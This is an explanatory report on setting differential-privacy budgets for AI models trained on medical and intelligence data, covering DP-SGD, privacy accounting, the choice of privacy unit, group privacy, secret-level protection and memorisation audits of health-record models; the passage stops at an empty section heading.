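# Choosing a privacy budget for AI models trained on medical and national-security data

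## What a privacy budget is and how training spends it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation. Researchers first defined it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and the US Census Bureau, Israel's Ministry of Health, Apple and Google have since used it on real data. In machine learning, the computation is a training run and the result is the finished model. For example, a hospital might want to train a diagnostic model on its patients' chest X-rays and share the model with other hospitals. The model may retain some trace of those patients. DP can limit that trace, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Someone at the hospital has to decide how strict the limit should be by choosing a number, ε (epsilon), usually called the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

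A bad choice of privacy budget is hard to undo. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who receives a model's weights (its trained parameters) can copy them and examine them without limit. The hospital cannot recall them, so it needs a guarantee that will hold even against attacks nobody has tried yet. A failed attack doesn't provide that, because it shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A DP guarantee is a proof that covers any attacker, whatever else that attacker knows.

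One of the two attacks that matter most is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a known person's record uses the model's behavior on that record to guess whether it was in the training data. If everyone in that data had the same cancer, correctly guessing that the record was included reveals the person's diagnosis.

In reconstruction, the attacker tries to use the model to recover the content of a training record, such as a scan or the text of a clinical note. This is usually harder than a yes-or-no guess, because the attacker has to get many details right and often starts out knowing less.

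### The definition

Let D be the hospital's full dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. Two such datasets are neighbours. (Whether "one record" means one scan or everything about one patient is a separate decision, the privacy unit.) Let M be the training procedure, including all its random choices, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

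Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in the set S. The right side is the same probability for D′, multiplied by e^ε, where e is the constant 2.718…, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The limit also holds with the two datasets swapped, so one record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by much. If ε and δ were both zero, the model would not depend on the data at all and would be useless.

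Some papers instead define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one record with another. *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), puts that guarantee at roughly twice the strength for the same ε, so equal values of ε from two papers may not be comparable.

The budget, ε, is an exponent, which is what newcomers are most likely to misread. Ignoring δ, including one patient's scan in the training data can multiply the chance of any given output by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 20 when ε is 3, and 2,981 when ε is 8. If an output would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance without the scan, including it can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, 20 in 10,000 at ε = 3, and almost 30% at ε = 8. A real model may leak far less, but the proof guarantees only these upper limits.

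δ loosens the privacy guarantee, and a δ that is too large makes the guarantee meaningless. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, gave an example in its draft guidance on DP, since replaced by the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data without noise still satisfies the definition if δ is larger than 1/n. The convention is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest 1/n^1.1, which is about 0.000007 for 50,000 patients.

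The usual method of private training does not fail in that all-or-nothing way, but ε still can't be interpreted without δ. In one conversion from the NIST draft, the same guarantee corresponds to ε = 1.45 if the analyst sets δ at 0.01, and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network privately is to limit each record's influence during training. Adding noise to the finished weights of a normally trained network works badly, because nobody has a tight general bound on how far one record can move those weights. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, DP-SGD, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure that improves a model in many small steps, each based on a small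 batch of examples.

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 scans, one per patient. A single step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch at random. Each scan enters with probability q = 0.01, so a batch holds about 500.
2. Compute a gradient for each scan separately. This is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, describing how the error on that scan would change if the parameter changed.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length, C. If C is 4 and a gradient has length 12, divide it by three; leave a gradient of length 3 alone.
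4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the sum, with standard deviation σC. The multiplier σ (sigma) is the hospital's choice.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

Clipping each scan's gradient before summing guarantees that no scan can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise then hides a shift of that size. Many engineers clip gradients in ordinary training too, but there they can do it after averaging, which doesn't limit the effect of any single record. With C at 4 and σ at 4, one patient can move the sum by at most 4 units, while the noise typically moves it by about 16 in any given direction. The model can still learn what many patients share, because 500 scans that all pull the same way can move the sum by up to 2,000, but the noise mostly hides what is peculiar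 to one patient.

The clipping length C doesn't affect ε, because the noise scales with it, but it affects how well the model learns. If C is too small, the average clipped gradient can point in quite a different direction from the true gradient, and if it is too large, training adds too much noise. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### How the cost adds up

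Each use of the same data uses up some of the privacy budget, and the rule for calculating the total is called composition. In its simplest form, the ε values add up, and so do the δs. Suppose the hospital releases ten models over several years, all trained on the same patients, each with ε = 1. Each release looks strict, but together they guarantee only ε = 10, where the factor e^ε is about 22,026. If the hospital had instead trained each model on a different tenth of its patients, the total would have stayed at ε = 1, because no record would have gone into more than one model.

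Training runs that are never released can also spend the privacy budget. If a team trains twenty versions of a model on the same scans and publishes the best one, its choice depends on all twenty runs. Adding up the twenty budgets gives a valid upper limit on the total spent, but other rules give a tighter limit for this case.

Once a model is trained, any calculation that doesn't go back to the private data leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. Other hospitals can therefore query the model a million times, or train it further on their own patients' data, without spending more of the first hospital's budget.

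A single training run is a composition of many steps, often thousands, and simple addition gives a total far larger than necessary. A privacy accountant is a routine that calculates a tighter total. It uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and its probability under D′. Because the noise is random, the loss varies from step to step, and simple addition ignores the fact that thousands of steps are very unlikely to all have high losses. The accountant that Abadi and colleagues devised adds up the statistical moments of the loss (summaries of how it spreads) over the steps and converts the total into ε and δ only at the end.

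For a batch probability of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 after 100 passes through the data, while the new accountant gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The training was the same in both calculations, so the model would have leaked just as much; the new accountant only proved a tighter bound. Later accountants have lowered ε further, though by less in long runs. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with a million records, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1, a newer method lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 after one pass but only from 4.95 to 4.62 after a hundred. Anyone comparing an old budget with a recent one should check which accountant produced each.

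Besides δ, the accountant takes the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps. More noise lowers ε, while larger batches and longer training raise it. When the noise is heavy, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times the training only about doubled it in the example above. The hospital can fix the noise and stop training when the budget runs out, or it can choose ε and the training length, then find the noise level that gives that ε.

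Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from training because an attacker cannot know which batches contained a given scan. At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, the scan is absent from 99 batches in 100 on average, and those steps reveal nothing about it. If the privacy loss per step would be small without sampling, sampling multiplies it by roughly q. The larger the loss per step, the less sampling reduces it in relative terms.

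But the discount depends on how the software draws its batches. The standard calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is independently included or left out at random for every batch. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, does this by default, according to *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026). Many large systems instead shuffle the whole dataset and cut it into equal batches because this is more efficient, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) also treats shuffling as the practical case. The two methods need different privacy calculations because, under shuffling, a record placed in one batch can't appear in the others in that pass. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues found it common to train with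 shuffled batches and report the ε for Poisson sampling, a practice they trace to the experiments of Abadi's team. The proofs then available for shuffling gave a weaker guarantee. A budget of 3 calculated this way may be roughly right, but it is based on a sampling method that the training run didn't use.

Reported budgets may also overstate the privacy loss, because the accounting assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, whereas the hospital releases only the last version. Ponomareva and colleagues expect better proofs to show that models trained this way are more private than their ε suggests. They may well be right, but the proofs they could point to relied on mathematical conditions that deep neural networks generally don't meet, so for now a hospital can't lower its ε for this reason.

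### What the guarantee leaves out

DP limits what a released model reveals about individual training records, and does very little else. It does not encrypt the scans or control who can open them, so a thief who copies the raw files gets everything, whatever the ε. It also does not hide facts about the population as a whole. If the model learns that a certain shadow on a smoker's X-ray usually means emphysema, anyone can apply that knowledge to a smoker whose scan was never in the training data. The inference may harm that person, but DP does not count it as a breach because it would have been possible without their record. A model that could not support such inferences would be useless for diagnosis.

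### Disagreement over what counts as strong

Sources mostly agree that an ε of 1 or less is strong. Ponomareva and colleagues use that word for the range, and the NIST draft called it a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Above 1, the labels differ. The Google guide calls budgets up to 10 "reasonable". *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a 2025 review of 74 studies by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, labels budgets of about 5 to 10 "strong" and keeps "very strong" for those near 1. The factor e^ε rises from 148 at ε = 5 to 22,026 at ε = 10, so the review's "strong" label covers very different guarantees.

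*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) goes further and describes 10 to 15 as an accepted "sweet spot" for healthcare. Its own model has an ε of about 13.4, which corresponds to a factor (e^ε) of about 660,000. The system uses federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their raw records. The paper argues that the budget only has to stop the central server from reconstructing exact inputs, not defeat an attacker with unlimited computing power. This is coherent if reconstruction by the server is the only concern, but it offers little assurance to a patient who doesn't want to be identified as a member of the dataset. The paper also cites large budgets at Apple and the Census Bureau, but these show what other organisations have accepted for other data, such as phone keyboard use, and are a poor guide for cardiac records.

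*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that the inventors of DP regard an ε of 1 or less as safe, and argues that large budgets provide no real guarantee. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that the label "differential privacy" can suggest protection that a large budget doesn't provide. Ponomareva and colleagues agree that an ε above 10 is not enough, on its own, to show that data is anonymous. They still prefer such a budget to no limit, partly because attacks have recovered less from models trained with even very large budgets than from models trained without one. The size of that reduction depends on the attack, and estimating an attacker's chance of success from ε requires further analysis.

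For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy. The experts agreed that anyone using it should publish ε, δ and the privacy unit, but showed limited consensus on the normal range for some of the parameters. Labels such as "strict" and "loose" are therefore unclear without a number. In this report, a strict budget means an ε of about 1 or less, a moderate one is between 1 and 10, and a loose one is above 10.

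## Deciding what the budget protects: a scan, a patient or a shared secret

DP limits the influence of "one record" but doesn't define a record. Whoever trains the model does that by choosing the privacy unit, and nobody can interpret their ε until they name it. In the X-ray example, each patient had one scan, so protecting a scan was the same as protecting a patient. Most medical data has several records per patient. Suppose the hospital now wants to train a language model on 50,000 clinical notes, 20 from each of 2,500 patients. It could promise ε = 0.5 per note or ε = 0.5 per patient. The per-patient promise is far stronger and needs far more noise.

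### Notes and patients

If the unit is a note, neighbouring datasets differ by one note. This is a form of what NIST calls *event-level privacy*, where the unit is one event, such as a transaction or a row of a table. Someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether a particular note was in the training data, but they may learn a good deal about the patient. If a patient's 20 notes all mention that they have HIV, removing one leaves 19 that still do. The note-level guarantee ensures only that those two datasets would produce similar models. Similarly, for a patient who has a chest X-ray every year, a scan-level guarantee hides only one visit.

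If the unit is a patient, neighbouring datasets differ by all the data from one person. Computer scientists usually call this user-level privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends units of this size or larger whenever possible. Its example is a banking assistant whose customers each have many chats. Protecting each chat separately may not stop a model from memorising an account number that appears in several of them.

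The protected unit can also be a whole hospital. A group of hospitals might want to protect all of each member's patients together, so that the model reveals little about any one hospital. But according to the same guide, private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and no consortium is likely to have that many hospitals.

Medical papers don't always use the patient as the privacy unit. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) trained a medical chatbot on conversations between doctors and patients, with DP at each of three stages: imitating doctors' replies, learning a score for good replies, and adjusting the chatbot to score well. The default unit is a single training example, such as one question with its answer. In an appendix, Bhujel acknowledges that healthcare may require protection for a whole conversation or a whole patient, which would take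 more noise or fewer training steps at the same ε, and leaves this as an extension. Bhujel also avoided splitting any conversation between the training and test sets, which makes the evaluation fairer but doesn't change the privacy unit.

The chatbot's reported budget is also inconsistent. All three stages draw on the same collection of conversations, and the text gives the total ε as the sum of the three. But the accounting table lists the version with a "total" of 7 as using 7 at each stage, which adds up to 21, though a tighter accounting method would give less. The protection for a patient whose conversation was used in all three stages depends on the combined ε and on how many examples came from that conversation.

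Defining the budget per patient doesn't guarantee per-patient protection either. *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees* (2024) defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in the data of a single user. But in its outline of DP-SGD, the algorithm computes a gradient for each data point and masks the contribution of "any single data point". The two descriptions match only if every patient supplies one data point, or if the software groups each patient's notes before clipping. Someone judging a claimed budget should therefore ask what the software clipped and sampled.

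### From one note to twenty

A note-level guarantee does imply something about patients, through a rule called group privacy. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the same dataset without one of a patient's notes, D₂ without two, and so on. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the guarantee applies at every step:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Substituting the lower line into the upper one gives

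Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Every further note multiplies the probability by another e^ε and adds a term to the bracket. After k notes, the result is

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ

If each record is protected with parameters ε and δ, a person who contributes k records is protected with a privacy budget of kε. The additive part of that person's guarantee is δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The sum in brackets has k terms and the last is the largest, so k·e^((k−1)ε) × δ is a simpler, slightly looser limit on the additive part.

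If each of a patient's 20 notes at the hospital has ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the patient's ε is 10, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.6 for one note to about 22,000 for the patient. The simple limit on the patient's δ is 20 × e^9.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2.67, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Adding up the terms exactly gives a limit of 0.34, which is still far too high because, with 2,500 patients, δ should be well below 1/2,500, or 0.0004.

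The hospital could start from a much smaller δ, but for the same training run this would mean a larger ε, which the rule then multiplies by 20. To promise ε = 1 per patient under this rule, it would need ε = 0.05 per note.

### Accounting for the patient directly

Group privacy gives pessimistic bounds partly because it uses only ε and δ and ignores the shape of the noise. A privacy accountant that uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian can give a tighter bound. In the simplest case, a single sum has just enough noise to give each note ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A patient's 20 notes can move that sum 20 times as far as one note can. Calculating the privacy loss for this larger shift gives the patient a δ of about 0.009 at ε = 10, compared with 0.34 from the general rule. If δ stays at 10⁻⁵, the patient's ε is about 15.6, which is a very weak guarantee but still a meaningful one, unlike the general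 rule's.

A more precise calculation of ε can't make up for too little noise, so the hospital has to change the training. It can cap the number of notes per patient. With the same noise, keeping four notes per patient lowers the patient's ε to about 2.3 and leaves 10,000 of the 50,000 notes for training. Keeping one lowers it to 0.5 and leaves 2,500. Alternatively, the hospital can keep all 20 notes per patient and add 20 times as much noise.

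It can also combine each patient's notes into one gradient and clip that, which uses all the text while limiting the patient's total influence. But each batch is then drawn from only 2,500 patients, however many notes they have. A batch of 500 patients includes each patient with probability 0.2, whereas a batch of 500 notes included each note with probability 0.01, so random sampling reduces the privacy loss much less. A batch of 25 patients restores the 0.01 probability, but the noise is then added to the sum of only 25 clipped gradients instead of 500, so it obscures more of the signal.

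Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared the two units on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each setting, they trained 200 models, each on the earlier ECGs of a random half of the patients. They then checked whether training on a patient's earlier ECGs changed a model's predictions on that patient's later ones. Without DP it often did, shifting the predictions towards the patient's old state of health. A patient who came back with a new condition was more likely to get a false all-clear from a model trained on their own past records, so memorisation can harm patients even without an attacker.

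When the privacy budget protected individual ECGs, DP reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Even at ε = 1, the strictest budget the team tried, a substantial share of later ECGs still got significantly different predictions. When the budget protected whole patients, the effect almost vanished. In MIMIC-ECG, the smaller dataset, the team found no affected later ECGs at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and two at ε = 1,000. In the larger dataset, they found none at any budget.

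The formal guarantee can't explain why patients were protected at ε = 1,000, because a guarantee that loose is mathematically empty. Most of the protection may have come from clipping, a little noise, and the team's decision to keep only each person's most recent training ECG, which made the patient the unit of privacy. Discarding the other recordings also reduced accuracy, because the models had less data to learn from. Knolle and colleagues therefore think their results overstate how much accuracy is lost with patient-level DP, and that methods which keep several records per patient would close some of the gap on large datasets.

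All of this assumes that the hospital knows which records belong to whom. A patient with two entries in the database counts as two units, so an advertised ε of 1 is about 2 for that person. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that data almost never comes with a perfect identifier for every person, so developers usually protect each account or ID number instead. The protection does at least weaken gradually with each extra account rather than disappear. Relatives are a harder problem, because a daughter's notes may record her mother's breast cancer, and removing every note in the mother's own file would leave that record in place.

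### Facts with many authors

In text, one person's secret often appears in other people's messages. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice texting Bob about her divorce, which Bob then discusses with Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages, and even deleting her whole conversation with Bob would leave the one between Bob and Charlie. User-level DP can protect Alice only as well as withholding her own data would, so it gives her little protection here.

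They also reject the idea that a fact becomes less sensitive as more people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for about a year before publishing anything. A model trained on their emails could have picked up the names of suspects or sources from hundreds of accounts. Removing duplicate text might not have helped, because the reporters described the same matters in different words.

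Security data often looks like those emails. Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model on its reports, and 60 of them, by 25 officers, mention that a certain clerk in a foreign ministry passes on documents. If each report gets ε = 0.5, group privacy protects the fact about the clerk only at ε = 30. If each officer gets ε = 0.5 instead, the figure is 12.5. Neither guarantees the clerk much, even though 0.5 looks strict. For emails, the synthetic-data guide describes a stronger method, which assigns each message to everyone who sent or received it and then caps the messages per person. That would cover more of what the officers know, but no reports would be assigned to the clerk, who neither sent nor received them.

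Sometimes the secret is about a place rather than a person. Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy* recounts that in November 2017 Strava, a company whose app records runs and bike rides, published a heat map of about a billion activities by its 27 million users. The map named nobody, but Fortune (2018) reported that the following January an Australian analyst, Nathan Ruser, noticed that it clearly showed activity around US military bases in war zones. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report that soldiers' jogging routes had traced the internal layout of one large base, which couldn't be seen on Google's or Apple's satellite maps.

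According to Help Net Security's *Strava user heatmap reveals patterns of life in western military bases*, the company left activities that users had marked as private out of its heatmap and cropped routes around the privacy zones they had set. But each user's settings covered only that user's data, so a soldier who opted out removed one trace from a path that many others had also run.

A strict DP budget per user could have failed in the same way. A simpler map might count each user once, in a single square, and add noise to every count to give ε = 1 per user. The noise would typically shift a count by one or two, so a desert square where 200 soldiers exercise would still show roughly 200, next to empty squares showing roughly zero. To hide the base at ε = 1, the mapmaker would have to treat all 200 soldiers as one unit and add about 200 times as much noise, which would also hide every village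 with a few dozen runners.

None of this breaks the DP guarantee, which never covered facts about a population. The secret in the Strava case was such a fact. *What Can Fitness Apps Teach Us About Group Privacy?* similarly argues that aggregation can protect each person's identity while still exposing the group and, through it, its members. (In that paper, "group privacy" means a group's interest in not being located or profiled, not the rule about k records.) The US military responded by cutting off the data, banning troops and civilian defence staff from using geolocation features on personal or official devices in operational areas.

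Brown and colleagues conclude even more broadly that language models should learn only from text meant for the public. That would rule out most of the models worth building for a hospital or an intelligence agency. They accept, however, that DP suits data in which each person contributes a record about themselves, and that real leakage is often well below the proven upper limit.

### What happens to repeated information

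How far below has to be measured. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) did this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* using canaries, which are items planted in the training data to measure memorisation. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four small language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, including VaultGemma, which Google had already pretrained with DP. They attacked each model by giving it the text just before a canary and checking whether its output contained the address or number.

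Without DP, the models reproduced far more of the canaries that were repeated more often. Llama 3.2 reproduced 16% of the canaries that appeared five times in its training data, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 reproduced 88% at ten copies. The other two models needed more repetition, but at 50 copies Gemma 3 reproduced 62% and VaultGemma 46%. Each frequency group contained different canaries, so the researchers also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 canaries at every frequency. Average extraction rose from zero at one copy to 90% at ten.

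They then tested DP-SGD's gradient clipping with and without its added noise. Clipping alone delayed the leak in some models, but the attack still recovered every canary from Llama at 50 copies, and Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, the attack recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, 960 of them on canaries with 50 copies. It also recovered nothing when the team tried ten random outputs per canary, or when they tested budgets of 3 and 8 at 1, 10 and 50 copies.

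This result is encouraging for repeated information and far better than the proof suggests. With one example as the unit, group privacy turns ε = 5 into ε = 250 for an item with 50 copies, which is no meaningful guarantee. In training, though, the copies rarely land in the same batch, so the noise usually has to mask only one at a time. But the experiment used exact copies of short strings and an attacker who made at most ten attempts at each. It provides little evidence about a fact that 60 reports each describe differently, or about an attacker who wants to confirm a suspicion and doesn't need the exact words. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger prompts, more samples or larger models could reveal more.

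The protection also made the models less accurate. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, VaultGemma's from 54% to 32%, and Gemma 2's from 87% to 74%. The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing.

### Protecting named secrets

An organisation that wants to hide a fact could try to make the fact itself the unit of protection. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) propose a definition along these lines, called secret protection, in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*. In their example, a trading company trains a coding assistant on its own software. All employees will use the assistant, but some of the code contains trading strategies that most of them aren't supposed to see.

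The company first lists its secrets and marks which files contain each one. It then sets two numbers, p and r, for each secret. The attacker starts with a list of possible versions of the secret, each with a prior probability of at most p. After studying the model, the attacker's chance of naming the right version must be at most r. The company can set a lower r for a valuable strategy than for a routine file-handling tool.

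Unlike ordinary DP, which hides whether a record was in the data, this definition assumes that the existence of each secret and the list of files containing it are public, and limits only reconstruction of the secret's content. It can also let the model reveal harmless parts of a file, such as the names of the standard libraries the file uses.

Some secrets appear in many more files than others, and in an ordinary DP-SGD run the most repeated secret would determine the noise level for everything. Ganesh and colleagues' training method therefore gives each file a weight between 0 and 1, and files with higher weights enter batches more often. An optimisation routine maximises the total weight while capping the combined weight of the files that contain any one secret, with a lower cap for secrets that need more protection. The software then looks for the smallest amount of noise that meets every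 secret's privacy limit.

They tested this on about 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers. Real secrets weren't available for public research, so they used 100,000 fairly rare words as stand-ins, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They set p at one in 10 billion and r between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. Compared with DP-SGD on the whole dataset, the weighting cut the necessary noise roughly eightfold and the model's loss on test data by about 7.5%. Both methods had to meet the same limits on reconstruction, so the eightfold reduction comes from choosing the data better, not from giving up standard DP.

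The limit on an attacker's chance of success, r, has to be read together with p, the chance of guessing the secret beforehand. Many secrets in security work are easy to guess, such as which of 20 officials is the source. Under the paper's bound, noise that limits a one-in-10-billion guess to a 1 in 1,000 chance of success also limits a one-in-20 guess to about 9%. An agency that sets r without considering what an attacker already suspects could add far too much noise or far too little.

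Before any of this mathematics can be applied, someone has to decide what the secrets are and find every document that contains them. Ganesh and colleagues say this may be the most challenging step in practice. For software, they suggest checking code that imports a library containing a secret algorithm, since that code may reveal it too, and using the edit history to see which files the members of a sensitive project have touched. They didn't test these ideas. Intelligence reports have fewer such links, and their writers use code names and paraphrase. Brown's team had already noted in 2022 that "secret-level" DP, which they described as the ideal for text, would require knowing where each secret begins and ends, something DP was designed to avoid. If an analyst misses 10 of the 60 reports about the clerk, the calculated limit for that secret is wrong.

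### Whose risk is it?

Ganesh's team have a broader argument for relaxing DP. They say its strictness makes sense when one party trains the model and other people bear the risk, as with a hospital and its patients. The trading company owns both the model and the secrets, so it bears the risk itself if it accepts a higher chance of a leak in return for a better assistant. It may also know that one file matters much more than another, which DP with a uniform budget can't take into account.

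The argument applies well to some security data. If a defence ministry trains a maintenance assistant on its own repair manuals and a detail leaks, the ministry bears most of the loss. It is also well placed to judge which details matter. Classification rules may restrict how it uses the manuals, but they don't change who bears the risk.

It works much less well for files about people. An agency may legally own its reports on citizens and informants, and it gets the better model, but an informant exposed by that model may be killed. A hospital is in the same position, except that its patients can at least sometimes ask what happened to their data. Exposure also harms the agency, since other informants will be less willing to talk, so it could set a very low r for every informant. But the protection would then depend on how much the agency values each person, and that person would have no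 say in it.

Treating membership as public causes a separate problem. Employees of the trading company can know that a secret investment library exists without learning anything useful. But an informant's existence is itself secret, so an attacker who learns that an agency holds a file on a particular official, or that several reports rely on a source in a particular office, may not need the contents. The same is true of an attacker who learns that a citizen's name appears in a counter-terrorism database.

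An agency that trains on files about people has good reason to keep differential privacy, with the person as the unit, and to link each report to everyone it concerns as well as to its author. It can still set separate limits for facts like the location of a base. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a single training run can provide guarantees for more than one unit, though it then needs enough noise to meet whichever guarantee requires the most.

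## Testing how much a medical model leaks without added noise

The noise that a strict privacy budget requires is easier to justify if a model trained without it would expose patients. This is unusually hard to test in medicine, because a model can produce the same output whether it has memorised a patient's record or generalised from many records. Suppose a model is given the first half of a patient's record, which mentions metformin and high blood sugar, and predicts a diagnosis of diabetes. It may have memorised that record during training, or it may have learned that people who take metformin usually have diabetes, in which case it would have predicted the same for someone whose record it had never seen.

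Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that a model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. If a 36-year-old has only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not predict tuberculosis merely because that patient had the disease in the training data.

Real cases are rarely this clear, so auditors need a control. They can run the same test on held-out patients, whose records come from the same source but were not used in training. Any success with those patients must come from generalising, so only the difference between the two groups is evidence of memorising. Auditors can also give each record a random value that the model could not predict from medical knowledge.

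### The Imperial College audit

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues at Imperial College London used both controls in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), where EHR stands for electronic health record. They trained a model without DP on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a widely used research collection of de-identified hospital records, and held out another 28,560. Each record is a sequence of tokens, which here are codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time between events. The model, a small relative of the early language model GPT-2, has 49.5 million parameters and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The team tested it early in training, when it scored best on held-out data, and at the end of a four-day run.

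They first tested whether the model could reconstruct patient records. They chose 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with long records, gave the model up to 400 tokens of each record, and had it predict the next 100. Accuracy rose for both groups as the model was given more of the record. It was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients, and only at the two later stages, when the model was given at least 320 tokens. Without the held-out group, the rising accuracy could have been mistaken for large-scale memorisation.

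The depression test was closer to a real attack. The team took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a depression diagnosis. They gave the model just enough of the start of each record to single it out from the training records, leaving out the depression code. The model generated 20 continuations per patient, each up to 1,000 tokens. At the best stage, depression appeared in 982 of 6,000 continuations for training patients (16.4%) and in 1,010 of 6,000 for held-out patients (16.8%). The differences at the other two stages were also within the range of chance. For patients who never had the diagnosis, the model produced it 11% to 12% of the time, which is close to its rate in the dataset. The test may have missed some leakage because the short openings gave the model little information. In about a third of patients with depression, the code also first appears after token 1,000,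 so many continuations may have stopped too soon.

The last test used canaries, as Noor's team did with planted email addresses and phone numbers. In the original method, introduced by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2019, auditors check whether a language model assigns a much higher probability to the planted sequence than to similar ones it never saw. The Imperial team used the smallest possible canary, a random label of A or B. They trained a second model on the same records with a label added to the end of each, then gave it each record without the label and compared the probabilities it assigned to A and B. Since the labels have nothing to do with anyone's health, a model that had only generalised would, on average, give the right label no higher a probability than the wrong one.

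If π is the probability of the right label when A and B are the only options, a patient's memorisation score is

μ = 2π − 1

A score of 0 means the model has no preference, 1 means it is certain of the right label, and −1 means it is certain of the wrong one. Without memorisation, the scores should spread evenly around 0, so the team counted how many more patients scored far above 0 than equally far below it. They also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (here, a patient labelled A above one labelled B, or the reverse). An AUROC of 0.5 (50%) is equivalent to guessing, and 1 (100%) is perfect.

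For training patients, the AUROC rose from 0.512 at the early stage to 0.549 at the best stage. For held-out patients, it stayed between 0.498 and 0.503. With this many patients, 0.549 is far outside the range of chance, so the model had retained some information about individuals beyond general medical knowledge, but very little. At the best stage, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1, a difference equal to 3.6% of all training patients. Only one scored above 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 75%, and one scored below −0.5.

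The test could also find little leakage because it isn't sensitive enough, so the team tried it on a model they had deliberately overfitted by training it for far too long on just 1,000 patients. The model recovered those patients' canaries almost perfectly and, with enough context, their records too. On held-out patients, it was usually confident but right only about half the time, with 11,536 scoring above 0.5 and 11,588 below −0.5, so a confident prediction alone is not evidence of memorisation. This control shows that the test can detect heavy memorisation, but not how slight memorisation must be for the test to miss it.

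The canaries were in a separate model because they can't be added to a model after training. The two models predicted deaths and admissions about equally well, so they probably memorised to a similar degree. However, retaining a label is not the same as leaking a diagnosis. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) propose canaries as a stand-in for the leakage of clinical facts in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, but acknowledge that they haven't yet shown how closely the two are related for individual patients.

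### Testing with prompts alone

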